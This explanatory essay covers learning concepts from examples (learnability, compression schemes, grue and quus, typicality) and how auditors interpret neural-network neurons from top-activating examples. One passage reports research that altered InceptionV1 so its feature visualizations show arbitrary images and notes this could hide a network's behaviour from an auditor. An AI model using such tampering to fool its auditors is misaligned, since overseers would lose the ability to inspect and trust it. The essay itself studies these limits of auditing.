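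Gold also proved that for some classes, no learner can identify every set in the class. One such class, as Beros and colleagues recount, consists of an infinite set and all its finite subsets. Suppose the infinite set is all whole numbers, and the learner is shown the number 1 over and over. The learner must eventually guess {1}, because that might be the whole set. It is then shown 2 as well, until it guesses {1, 2}, and so on. The examples will eventually include every whole number, but the learner keeps changing its guess and never settles on "all whole numbers".

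Dana Angluin later proved that a class in which a computer can decide membership is learnable exactly when every concept has a tell-tale and a program can list the tell-tales. A tell-tale is a finite set of a concept's members that is not fully contained in any smaller concept inside it. For the threshold 53, the number 53 is a tell-tale, because every concept in the class that contains 53 also contains everything above it. In Gold's class, "all whole numbers" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of whole numbers is itself a smaller concept in the class. Some fairly rich classes meet both requirements, such as sets of strings that fit a template with blanks.

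The cognitive scientists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths described a way in which positive examples can favour narrow concepts by degrees. Suppose the auditor knows that somebody drew the examples at random from the concept itself. A concept with few members then gives each of them a higher chance of appearing. After *n* independent draws, the probability of a concept *h* that contains all the examples is proportional to

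*P*(*h*) × (1 / size of *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>

where *P*(*h*) is its probability before the auditor saw any examples. This is the size principle. If the lowest of three examples is 60, the threshold 60 (which accepts 41 numbers) gains a factor of (100/41)<sup>3</sup>, or about 15, over the threshold 1 (which accepts 100). With twelve examples the factor is about 44,000.

Even so, if all thresholds were equally likely at first, then after twelve such examples the probability that *k* is exactly 60 is only about 24%. The probability that it lies between 51 and 60 is about 91%.

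These figures depend on how the examples were chosen. If somebody picked twelve numbers without regard to the concept and the device happened to accept them all, the labels would be equally likely under every threshold up to 60. An engineer who collects the twelve messages with the highest "threat" scores isn't drawing at random from the concept either. Those messages may resemble each other because they are extreme, so an auditor who applied the size principle would probably infer too narrow a concept.

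### Compression schemes

A few examples can also replace a larger sample. Moran and colleagues describe a sample of 100 numbers, each labelled by whether it lies in some unknown interval. Someone who keeps only the smallest and largest accepted numbers can recover all 100 labels by accepting everything from one to the other and rejecting the rest. For rectangles in the plane with horizontal and vertical sides, four points are enough, one for each side.

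A sample compression scheme has two parts, a compressor and a reconstructor. The compressor receives any labelled sample that fits some concept in the class and keeps a limited number of its examples, sometimes with a few extra bits of information. The reconstructor receives only what the compressor kept. It must use a rule fixed in advance to produce a concept that labels the whole sample correctly. A support vector machine works in much the same way, because its boundary depends on only some of its training examples.

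The kept examples are useless without the reconstruction rule, just as stored exemplars are useless without a similarity function. Even with the rule, they guarantee only the labels of the sample. Suppose the device accepts numbers from 30 to 60, but the accepted numbers in the sample run from 35 to 50. The rule then reconstructs the interval as 35 to 50, which wrongly rejects 32. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth proved in 1986 that such errors are probably rare if the sample is random and much larger than the part the compressor keeps, but this doesn't guarantee that the reconstructed concept is the right one.

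The number of examples the compressor has to keep depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of items that the class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension of thresholds is 1, because no threshold accepts the smaller of two numbers and rejects the larger. For intervals it is 2, because no interval accepts the outer two of three numbers and rejects the middle one. For arbitrary sets of numbers from 1 to 100 it is 100.

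Littlestone and Warmuth asked whether every class of VC dimension *d* has a compression scheme whose size depends only on *d*. In 1995 Sally Floyd and Warmuth conjectured that a size proportional to *d* is enough. In 2016 Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff published the first bound that depends only on *d*, but it grows exponentially with *d*. In October 2026, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* still described the gap between the conjectured size and the proven bound as exponential.

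A month later, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) proved in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* that on the order of *d*<sup>2</sup> log<sup>2</sup> *d* examples, plus a smaller number of extra bits, always suffice. An AI system running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof without hints, for about $344. Its first scheme had a size of roughly *d*<sup>16</sup>, which it reduced in several steps. The human authors then simplified the proof.

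In this scheme, the two parties first order all the concepts in the class arbitrarily. Most of the examples that the compressor keeps are used only to divide the class into groups of concepts that label these examples identically. The reconstructor takes the first concept in each group. A smaller number of labelled examples then determines the weight of each of these concepts in a majority vote, which decides the label of every item.

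No one yet knows whether a size proportional to *d* suffices. The new bound describes how the number of examples grows, but it is not a practical guide to how many are needed. Two examples are enough for intervals, yet the constants in the proof would allow more than 8 billion.

Recursive teaching starts with the concepts that have the smallest teaching sets, removes them from the class, and repeats the process on the concepts that remain. In the class of single numbers and the empty set, each single number needs one example. Once these are removed, only the empty set is left, and it needs none. The recursive teaching dimension, which is the largest number of examples needed at any stage, is therefore 1 instead of 100. A learner who knows the procedure and receives no examples can conclude that the device accepts nothing, because a helpful teacher would have shown any number it accepts.

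For finite classes, the recursive teaching dimension is at most quadratic in the VC dimension, which is still the bound that Cai and colleagues cite. Mansouri and Zilles note that it can be 5/3 times the VC dimension. *RTD-Conjecture and Concept Classes Induced by Graphs* (2025) addresses the still-open conjecture that the recursive teaching dimension is always at most proportional to the VC dimension. For an auditor, the more serious limitation is that recursive teaching needs a teacher who follows the procedure. Nobody chooses a network's highest-scoring inputs this way, so the auditor can conclude nothing from the absence of an example.

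### Grue and quus

The auditor could justify assuming that the device has a threshold if they had read its circuit diagram. If they have seen only labels, two well-known philosophical examples suggest that nothing justifies this assumption.

Nelson Goodman, the critic of similarity, invented the word "grue" in the 1950s. A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. If the date is the end of this century, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" make different predictions about emeralds first examined next century. In the same way, a filter could flag threats until the end of the year and recipes from then on, and the auditor's twelve examples would look no different.

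Saul Kripke's example, from his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, concerns a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 plus 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person has always meant another function, quus:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as plus. If they meant quus, the right answer is 5.

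Both examples can be put as one argument:

1. The evidence for a concept consists of a finite number of cases.
2. For any finite set of cases that leaves some case out, at least two concepts agree on all the cases in the set and disagree on another.
3. The cases themselves do not favour either of these concepts.
4. Nothing else favours either of them.
5. Therefore, nothing justifies extending the cases in one way instead of the other.

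The second premise is a mathematical fact, the same one that left two concepts possible after 99 labels. Most replies therefore dispute the fourth premise by trying to name something that favours plus over quus or green over grue.

Goodman and Kripke draw different conclusions from the argument. Goodman's problem is about prediction. Nobody doubts what "green" means, and next century people will see what colour the emeralds are. Kripke's sceptic claims there is no fact about which function the person meant, so even someone who knew everything about the person could not find out.

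An auditor who wants to predict a filter's labels faces Goodman's problem, because the filter will give the next message a definite label. Kripke's problem concerns the concept the filter's makers intended. They have explained what they mean by "threat" with a finite number of words and examples, so when a message is unlike anything they considered, it isn't obvious what would make it one they meant to include.

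### What could favour one concept over another

Goodman's own answer was that people should go on using "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that they have used it in many successful predictions and have never used "grue" in any. This rule is sensible for choosing among human concepts, but a trained network has no history of using human words. Hoffmann and colleagues trained bird classifiers on compressed photographs, and the classifiers learned to use compression traces that most people have no word for.

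Goodman argued that whether green is simpler than grue depends on the vocabulary. Many people call green simpler because its definition doesn't mention a date. But a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before the date and green otherwise) would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. Computer scientists can measure a concept's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, but that length depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes the length by at most a fixed amount, which matters little for a huge body of data but could easily decide between two candidates when there are only twelve examples.

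Compression schemes offer another measure of simplicity, the number of examples the compressor must keep. Moran and colleagues describe this as a formal version of Occam's razor, and it supports a guarantee about random new cases. But it does not determine which concept is the natural continuation of the sample. In the scheme of Cai and colleagues, the two parties may put the concepts in any order, even one that starts with grue-like concepts. They will recover the sample's labels with any order, but the labels of other items may depend on which order they choose.

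The philosopher David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, because things that share them really are alike, and that we should prefer these when we interpret what somebody means. This preference counts against grue and quus, but it is less useful for choosing between the candidates an auditor is likely to face. "Threat" is hardly more natural than "hostile message", and compressed photographs really do differ physically from uncompressed ones, so naturalness does not clearly rule out compression as the concept.

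Another reply is that a person means plus if they would answer 125 when asked, even if nobody ever asks. Kripke objected that people are also disposed to make mistakes, and that being disposed to give an answer does not make it right. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply his challenge to language models and add that we would still need to know whether the disposition is for plus or for quus.

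The appeal to dispositions works better for machines than for people. A filter's program determines what label it would give to any message, so there is a fact about its concept even if there is none about a person's. But an auditor with a finite number of labels still has to discover that fact, and knowing it wouldn't show which labels are mistakes. Kripke pointed out that even a broken machine does whatever it is disposed to do, and counts as broken only because its designer intended something else.

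Kripke's own solution relied on shared practice, in which an answer is correct if it survives correction by the community. Barman and colleagues contrast speakers, whom other people keep correcting, with language models, which are tested against a benchmark, "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". The messaging service could come closer to a shared practice by letting users appeal and having its staff review the results. Over time this would clarify what the service means by "threat", but it would not reveal how the filter will label a new kind of message.

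The most promising reply for an auditor is inductive bias. Every learning system favours some concepts over others that fit its training examples equally well, because of how its engineers designed and trained it. If a device can represent only thresholds, the auditor can rule out every other concept. But Barman and colleagues note that transformers, the networks behind modern language models, can in principle carry out any procedure a computer can. Their design therefore excludes very little, so the auditor needs to know which concepts training makes likely.

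### How language models extend addition

Barman and colleagues investigated this by training several small open language models on 50,000 additions each, using numbers up to a certain length, then testing them on numbers up to four digits longer. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

Besides ordinary training, the experiments tested several ways of giving the models a more helpful bias. One, called auxiliary supervision, adds information about each number's value to the input and trains the model to track things such as carries. Another, based on an earlier method called Abacus, marks each digit's column.

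| Model | Longest numbers in training | Method | Correct at trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | Ordinary | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | Auxiliary | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Auxiliary | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Abacus | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
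| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | Ordinary | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | Auxiliary | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

An auditor who tested Lucie-7B only on numbers of up to 30 digits would have found it almost perfect. The Qwen3-0.6B results show how much the bias matters. The Abacus method contains no instructions for carrying, yet it raised accuracy on the longest numbers from zero to about a third, so the training sums alone did not determine how the model would continue.

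Looking inside a model could also mislead the auditor. After ordinary training, a simple classifier using Llama-3.2-1B's internal activity correctly predicted the last digit of the sum only 12.7% of the time, little better than guessing. After auxiliary supervision, its accuracy was 84.8%. The model now clearly represented something useful about the sum, but it still failed on almost all of the longest numbers.

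These failures are not quite cases of quus, because the models did not switch to another tidy rule. They may have been unable to represent longer numbers properly. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not fully separate this problem from a failure to apply the rule. No such experiment could settle Kripke's argument, since even a model that added thousand-digit numbers perfectly would have done only a finite number of sums.

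In another experiment they gave larger models an explicit procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but its steps were also right in only 24 of those. At 35 digits it got 39 sums right, and Llama-3.1-70B got none. The five-digit result shows that a correct answer is weak evidence that a system used a particular rule. The 24 doesn't measure how often the model could add, because it may have reached other sums by a different sound method.

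All of these are older open models, far weaker than the system that proved the compression bound in the same autumn, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the best current models can do. The method is still useful to an auditor of any system, because it tests well beyond the range of the training examples and checks the steps as well as the answers.

### Concepts that people specify with examples

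Researchers who use examples to specify a concept they are looking for inside a network run into the same problem. The best-known method of this kind is TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"), from 2018. For the concept of stripes, an algorithm finds the flat boundary that best separates a layer's activity on the user's striped pictures from its activity on random ones. The direction perpendicular to this boundary represents the concept. The user then measures how strongly this direction is associated with one of the network's classes, such as zebras.

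The user's pictures are a labelled sample, and the possible boundaries form a concept class with a very high VC dimension. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, a flat boundary can split 1,001 pictures into any two groups, unless their positions happen to be specially aligned. If the user supplies 50 striped pictures and 50 others, some boundary will almost certainly separate them perfectly, whatever the labels. The user therefore can't conclude anything from the direction without testing it on further pictures.

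Räz (2023) argues in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that more pictures reduce this problem but may not remove it. Räz, a philosopher of science, reviews TCAV and two other methods and finds that in all three, people specify or recognise a concept through a limited set of instances. Such a set leaves the concept's meaning open.

Network dissection compares the image regions that most activate a neuron with regions that a separate program has labelled "airplane", "tree" and so on. Its developers found a neuron that seemed to detect airplanes in a network trained to recognise places such as hangars and airfields. Räz replies that the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane. The program's list of labels is also limited, so the best match on the list may still be wrong. Feature visualization generates an artificial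 image that strongly activates a neuron. Researchers have to constrain this process to get natural-looking images, but the constraints can introduce misleading details, and a person still has to interpret the result.

Räz thinks TCAV does somewhat better, because users can choose as many examples as they like and vary them freely. He accepts that the methods provide evidence that networks learn relations between concepts, but he considers them unreliable on their own and proposes two remedies.

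His first suggestion is to use several methods that work in different ways and to trust a concept more if they all detect it. TCAV and feature visualization are a good pair because only feature visualization depends on generating images. If they agreed, the result would be less likely to be an accident of either method. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the concept is "airplane" rather than "shiny tube", because if every airplane in the pictures is a shiny tube with bars, both methods could point to "airplane" for the same wrong reason.

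The second remedy, artificial data, deals with this more directly. Researchers would generate images and label both the final classes, such as animals, and intermediate concepts, such as body parts and textures. They could then include shiny tubes that are not airplanes, and airplanes that are neither shiny nor barred. Like the label "52 no" for the threshold device, these images would rule out a concept that fits all the other examples. Räz thinks the main difficulty is finding a principled way to label the intermediate concepts. Researchers can also vary only the properties they think of, so the method doesn't rule out rival concepts that nobody has imagined.

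## Typicality: what the clearest examples say about the rest

The examples that identify a concept fastest often lie near its boundary, like 52 and 53 for the threshold device. People who want to illustrate a concept tend to choose examples far from the boundary. When asked for a bird, they name a robin rather than a penguin, and an engineer who prints a filter's twelve highest-scoring threats makes a similar choice. Psychologists use the term "typicality" for how good an example of a category people judge an item to be, and a robin has more of it than a penguin. They have studied typicality since the 1970s, and their findings help explain what an auditor can learn from the inputs that activate a network feature most.

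### Typicality, membership, frequency and confidence

A penguin is a poor example of a bird but is fully a bird, so typicality is different from membership. The two are related, though, because people often disagree about whether items of middling typicality are members. *Natural categories* (1978) found this disagreement over whether bookends are furniture.

The more typical of two items is not always the more common one. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, list 20 items of furniture in order of typicality. The footstool comes eighth and the telephone last, although American homes of the time surely contained more telephones than footstools.

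A classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to a label, is also distinct from typicality. The small filter with one stored threat and one stored harmless message gave an exact copy of its threat a 95% probability of being a threat. Suppose we extend its two scales and enter a strange message at a distance of 10 from the stored threat and 13 from the harmless message. Its similarities to them are exp(−10) and exp(−13), both practically zero. But the model divides the similarity to the threat by the sum of both similarities, so the strange message also gets a 95% probability of being a threat, even though it resembles neither stored example.

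### Family resemblance

Rosch and Mervis asked why some members of a category seem better examples than others. They started from Wittgenstein's suggestion that the things a word refers to may be linked by many overlapping similarities, as the members of a family are. They hypothesized that an item is typical to the extent that it shares attributes with other members of its category and not with members of other categories.

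In the first of six experiments, 400 students were given the names of everyday things and asked to list each thing's attributes. There were 20 items from each of six categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. Each student described six items, with a minute and a half for each, so each item had descriptions from 20 students. Two judges then removed attributes that were obviously false of an item and added any that were obviously true of it but that students had listed only for other items.

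An attribute's score was the number of items in the category that had it, from 1 to 20. An item's family resemblance was the sum of its attributes' scores. Suppose a category has four members, with the attribute pairs AB, BC, CD and DE. B, C and D each belong to two members and score 2, while A and E score 1. BC and CD have a family resemblance of 4, and AB and DE have 3. BC and CD should therefore seem more typical, even though no attribute belongs to all four members.

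Rosch and Mervis found high positive correlations between items' family resemblance and the typicality ratings other people had given them earlier. Four categories had only one attribute that all 20 members shared, and two had none. The shared attributes often didn't distinguish the category from others. For example, "you eat it" is true of all fruit, but also of bread.

The scoring method gives equal weight to each additional item that shares an attribute. Because this may be wrong, Rosch and Mervis also calculated a logarithmic version, in which the difference between 18 and 19 items matters less than that between one and two. Other experiments supported the second half of the hypothesis, that typical members share fewer attributes with neighbouring categories.

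Researchers can only measure correlations with natural categories, because people learned those categories long before the experiment. Rosch and Mervis also invented categories of letter strings and controlled how much the strings overlapped. People learned the strings with the most overlap more easily, identified them faster and rated them as more typical. This is better evidence that shared attributes produce typicality, at least in simple categories.

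Typical members of a category have the attributes that are widespread in it, so they tend to resemble one another more than the remaining members do. The five most typical weapons on Rosch and Mervis's list of 20 are the gun, knife, sword, bomb and hand grenade, but the list also includes fists, in 14th place, and words, in 18th. A reader who saw only the first five might wrongly conclude that all weapons are manufactured objects. Similarity among a category's clearest examples is therefore weak evidence that the category itself is narrow.

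### Exact concepts have good and bad examples too

Many psychologists took graded typicality as a sign that a concept was graded and had no exact definition. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, tested this inference on concepts that do have definitions. They repeated two of Rosch's experiments with four of the usual categories (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable) and four that seemed well defined (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure).

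In the first experiment, people rated how good an example each item was. In the second, they decided as fast as possible whether an item belonged to a category. The results followed the same pattern for both kinds of category. Even with odd numbers, people rated some as better examples than others, and they were faster to confirm that the better examples belonged.

Graded ratings don't show that people think being odd is a matter of degree. In their third experiment, Armstrong and colleagues asked new participants whether membership in odd number and the other exact concepts was a matter of degree, then had them rate the items. The participants judged the concepts to be well defined but still gave graded ratings.

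Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a concept may have two parts, a core that determines membership and a separate procedure for quickly identifying members. The core of "even number" might be divisibility by two, while the quick procedure might work best for numbers that look familiar or round. This would explain why people call 400 a better even number than 798 while knowing that both are even. Armstrong and colleagues argued that typicality ratings can't settle whether fruit has an exact definition, and they did not conclude that it has one.

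A classifier's scores don't show whether its concept has an exact extension. Suppose two filters give every message the same score between 0 and 1. One flags each message that scores above 0.5. The other flags each message with a probability equal to its score, so it flags a message scoring 0.6 60% of the time. The filters rank all messages identically, but only the first has an exact extension. To tell which kind of filter this is, an auditor has to study the decision rule or enter the same message repeatedly.

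Typicality can also distort people's judgements of membership. Educated adults are more likely to accept that an equilateral triangle is a triangle than that a scalene one is, although the definition covers both. If the people who label a filter's training messages make similar mistakes, they will miss unusual threats more often than typical ones, and the filter may learn to miss unusual threats too. An auditor who judges the results by eye is prone to the same error.

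People who rate the same items in the same setting usually agree well, but the ratings change with the setting. In the 1980s the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou asked American students to rate how typical various birds were. The students rated robins and eagles as typical from their own point of view, but favoured swans and peacocks when taking the point of view of an average Chinese citizen. Membership did not change, since a swan is a bird from either point of view. Ratings also depend on the category a person has in mind. On Rosch and Mervis's lists, the tomato is the 12th most typical of 20 vegetables and the 19th most typical of 20 fruits.

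### The inputs that activate a network feature most

A network feature's top-activating examples are the closest thing it has to a list of clearest cases. To collect them for a neuron in a language model, researchers run a large body of text through the model and record the neuron's activation at every token (a word or piece of a word). They keep the passages with the highest activations and usually highlight the tokens that activated the neuron most. For an image network, they do the same with photographs.

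Researchers then often ask another language model to describe in a few words what the passages have in common. To test the description, they can give it to a model that has not seen the passages and ask that model to predict the neuron's activations on new text. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the better the description.

The examples show only a tiny part of the neuron's behaviour. If researchers keep the top 20 tokens out of 10 billion, they keep one in every 500 million.

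They may not be typical in Rosch's sense either, because a neuron can respond most to extreme inputs. Under the weighted scoring rule for threats, a message with all four properties scores 10, and one that lacks only an insult scores 8, still far above the threshold of 1. If last month's messages include at least twelve with all four properties, all of the top twelve will contain an insult, even if most threats contain none. The auditor would then probably conclude that insults are essential to the concept, although they have the least weight of the four properties.

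The choice of dataset matters as much as a rater's point of view. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues reported what they called an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences that most activated a neuron in one dataset seemed to share a simple pattern, but the same neuron's top sentences in another dataset shared a different one. Either list alone would have convinced a reader that the neuron stood for one simple thing.

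For example, suppose one of the message filter's neurons responds to blades of any kind. Its top examples among the service's messages might all be threats with knives, so a reader would describe it as a threat detector. On a cooking forum, its top examples would be instructions for slicing onions.

### How well people predict a unit from its strongest inputs

If top-activating examples show what a unit responds to, people who have seen them should be able to predict how it responds to a new input. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). The units they tested were channels, each a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image.

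Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit, and two copies of another photograph that did too. The researchers had covered part of each copy with a square, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Each of the five versions of the experiment had fifty participants. Those who saw artificial reference images from feature visualization were right 67% of the time, and those who saw real photographs or a mixture of the two were right 66% to 67%. Participants who saw no reference images were still right 60% of the time, perhaps because a square over the main object in a photograph often has the largest effect. Reference images therefore improved accuracy by only six or seven percentage points.

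The task should have been fairly easy to do with top-activating examples, because the photograph was itself one of the unit's strongest inputs and the two squares differed as much as possible in their effects. Zimmermann and colleagues did not ask people to predict weak or moderate activations, which the reference images presumably reveal less about.

### What a peak leaves open

Knowing where a mathematical function reaches its highest value is generally not enough to describe it completely. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) used this observation to prove that nobody can use feature visualizations to predict the behaviour of an otherwise unknown network without strong assumptions about it.

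Suppose a unit's activation depends on one number between 0 and 10. The activation is lowest at 0, where it is 0, and highest at 7, where it is 5. If the auditor knows only this, the activation at 3 could be anything from 0 to 5. If the auditor also knows that the activation never changes by more than the number does, the activation at 3 must be between 1 and 3. Below 1, it couldn't reach 5 by 7, and above 3, it would have risen too fast from 0. If the auditor knew that the activation rose in a straight line from 0 to 7, those two points would determine every value between them.

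These assumptions play the same role as the concept class did for the number device. They are hard to justify for a neural network, as the invisibly altered bird photographs showed. The argument also applies to top-activating photographs, since the activations for a few photographs do not determine the activations for the rest.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed how misleading a peak can be in practice. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguishes ordinary photographs from images produced by the visualization process. The chosen unit responds to photographs as it did before, but for the artificial images it copies a unit the researchers designed, so they could make the visualization show anything, including the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Someone could use this method to hide a network's behaviour from an auditor. It wouldn't work if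 the auditor looked at top-activating photographs instead, because the unit's response to those is unchanged.

Untampered networks have a milder version of the problem. In the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers, the visualization for a class such as crocodiles produced activity that resembled the activity from crocodile photographs no more than the activity from photographs of other classes. Geirhos and colleagues also found that 2% to 4% of the units in three ordinary image networks did not activate on any training photograph. Some whole channels never activated either, but their visualizations looked just like those of active channels.

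The experiments from 2021 and 2023 used networks that are now old, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reports that InceptionV1's design made its later layers unusually hard to understand. When he retrained the network with ordinary design improvements, the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to at least 99%. The mathematical argument does not depend on the network's age, but cleaner networks might meet some of the assumptions it requires.

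### Sampling below the peak

One remedy is to collect examples from every level of activation. Researchers can divide a neuron's activations into ten bands and take two examples from each. The resulting list of 20 examples is no longer than the usual one.

Which examples make the list depends on how researchers divide a neuron's activations into bands. Suppose a neuron's highest activation is 10, 90% of its activations above zero are below 2, and the list includes two examples from each of ten bands. Bands of equal width put 16 of the 20 examples above 2, while bands with equal numbers of activations put only two there. The first list shows the neuron's strong responses in detail, and the second shows what usually activates it. Cammarata notes that the second method, which uses percentiles, is more common today, but he is wary of a single standard for all neurons.

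Weaker activations are often related to the strong ones. In Cammarata's examples, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and one for Donald Trump responds weakly to people connected with him. A description based on the strongest examples would be right about the centre of each concept but too narrow to cover everything that activates the neuron.

Even after sampling every activation level, the auditor still has to set a threshold by deciding whether a weak response to a steam engine counts as the network applying its *Titanic* concept. The list also contains only inputs that activated the neuron, so the auditor can't use it to measure sensitivity, which is how reliably the neuron activates on similar inputs.

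One way to choose a threshold is to find out which activations affect what the network does. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) investigated this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts language model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They conclude that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Both ends matter because these neurons' activations can be negative or positive.

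Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on each neuron before describing it, rather than relying on top-activating examples alone. They then tested the descriptions in three ways.

A language model read a description of a neuron and judged whether the neuron would activate in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, but random text is an easy comparison. A reader given the description "threats" could separate threats from random messages almost perfectly, even if the neuron responded to all hostile messages. High accuracy can also mislead when activations are rare. If a neuron activates in one passage in 1,000, and the model judges 95% of each kind of passage correctly, then for every 1,000 passages the model will correctly pick about one and wrongly pick about 50.

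In the second test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token. Tigges and colleagues switched the neuron off, which made the language model's predictions worse, and then substituted the predicted activations. At high activation levels, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair. This test is more demanding than the first because the predicted activations had to be good enough for the rest of the network to use.

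For the third, a model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the description includes something that causes the neuron to activate, because a property that merely accompanied the cause in the collected examples would be unlikely to produce stronger activations than those examples did. But this evidence concerns only the strongest activations, and the description could still be wrong about ordinary inputs.

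Tigges and colleagues report that the model depends more on stronger activations, and that descriptions can account for them more precisely. The descriptions are therefore best for the activations that most affect the model's output. But a good result for the strongest activations does not transfer to a wide range of weaker ones.

Even the range above the 97th percentile is much wider than a list of top examples. In a body of 10 billion tokens, it contains 300 million, or 15 million for each token in a top-20 list. Suppose an auditor applies this cut-off to a neuron in the message filter whose top examples are all threats. If 200 in every 100,000 messages are threats, and threats are as long on average as other messages, they contain about 0.2% of all tokens. Even if every token in those threats is in the neuron's top 3% of activations, 14 of every 15 tokens in that range come from harmless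 messages. The word "threat" could therefore be a good description of the top examples but a bad one of most of the range.

### Do most neurons have one main job?

Until recently, many researchers thought that descriptions of single neurons were bound to fail. Anthropic (2023) summarized the prevailing view that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. A list of this neuron's top examples might show only cats, giving a reader no reason to suspect that it also responds to cars.

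Early automated descriptions seemed to confirm this view. Cammarata recalls that in a project he started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the neurons' activity down into more features than there were neurons, hoping each feature would have one meaning.

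Several studies from 2026 suggest that researchers gave up on neurons too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse as the features of sparse autoencoders, meaning that a few are enough to account for a given piece of the model's behaviour. This sparsity makes neurons easier to study, but it does not show that each has a single meaning.

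In his essay, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activations. He calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis, and he says that the numbers depend on what counts as one thing and on how far into the weak activations one looks. In smaller samples that he studied more closely, he estimates that about 97% of poles are not arbitrary mixtures, considering strong activations.

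On one view, many neurons that seem polysemantic result from gradual growth. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The steps are like the chain AB, BC, CD, where each member shares a letter with the next but the first and last share none. Someone who saw only the two ends would call the neuron a mixture, and its strongest examples might leave out one end completely.

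Sometimes the examples look unrelated because the person or program reading them has looked at the wrong part of the text. A tool that Cammarata used assigned the *Titanic* neuron some unrelated roles, but in many of those passages the next word was "boat". The tool had analyzed only the words that came before. Tigges and colleagues make a similar point and cite Murphy and Medin, the psychologists behind the theory-theory, on how background knowledge can reveal what a varied set of cases has in common. They therefore group a neuron's activations by their role in the network's calculations. They find that most neurons have a single role or one that is overwhelmingly more important than the others. But some neurons have unrelated roles, including a Colorado neuron that occasionally also responds to tornadoes.

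*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) instead examines what a neuron contributes to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" on inputs that have little in common, some about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and others about the writer of the fourth Gospel.

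An existing automated description of when this neuron activates does not mention John. The neuron has its effect through negative activations, which an auditor who collected only the highest positive ones would miss.

The 1% figure concerns what neurons add to the output, so it does not mean that 99% of neurons respond to one kind of input. The John neuron, for example, counts as having one meaning even though passages about software and passages about the Bible both trigger it. An auditor who asks which inputs fall under the neuron's concept would still see two very different groups. The figure also does not establish that a description holds at every level of activation.

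The best evidence for one main job therefore concerns strong activations, which for Tigges and colleagues means roughly the top and bottom 3%. Researchers dispute how much of a model's behaviour these activations cover. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated part of Tigges and colleagues' experiment on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each model must keep at every token to prevent its error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had kept about 7.8% of the expert neurons in their model and left untouched another group that is always active. When inneratom-ai included that group and ranked all the neurons together, the same model needed 12% of them.

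These percentages rank neurons against each other at a single token. A neuron can be among the strongest 12% there even when its activation is ordinary for that neuron, so neither experiment directly measures how much each neuron's weak activations matter. The experiments do suggest that in many models an auditor can't discard everything outside a small range. inneratom-ai has not yet tested Cammarata's estimate of 90%, but plans to do so by labelling neurons.

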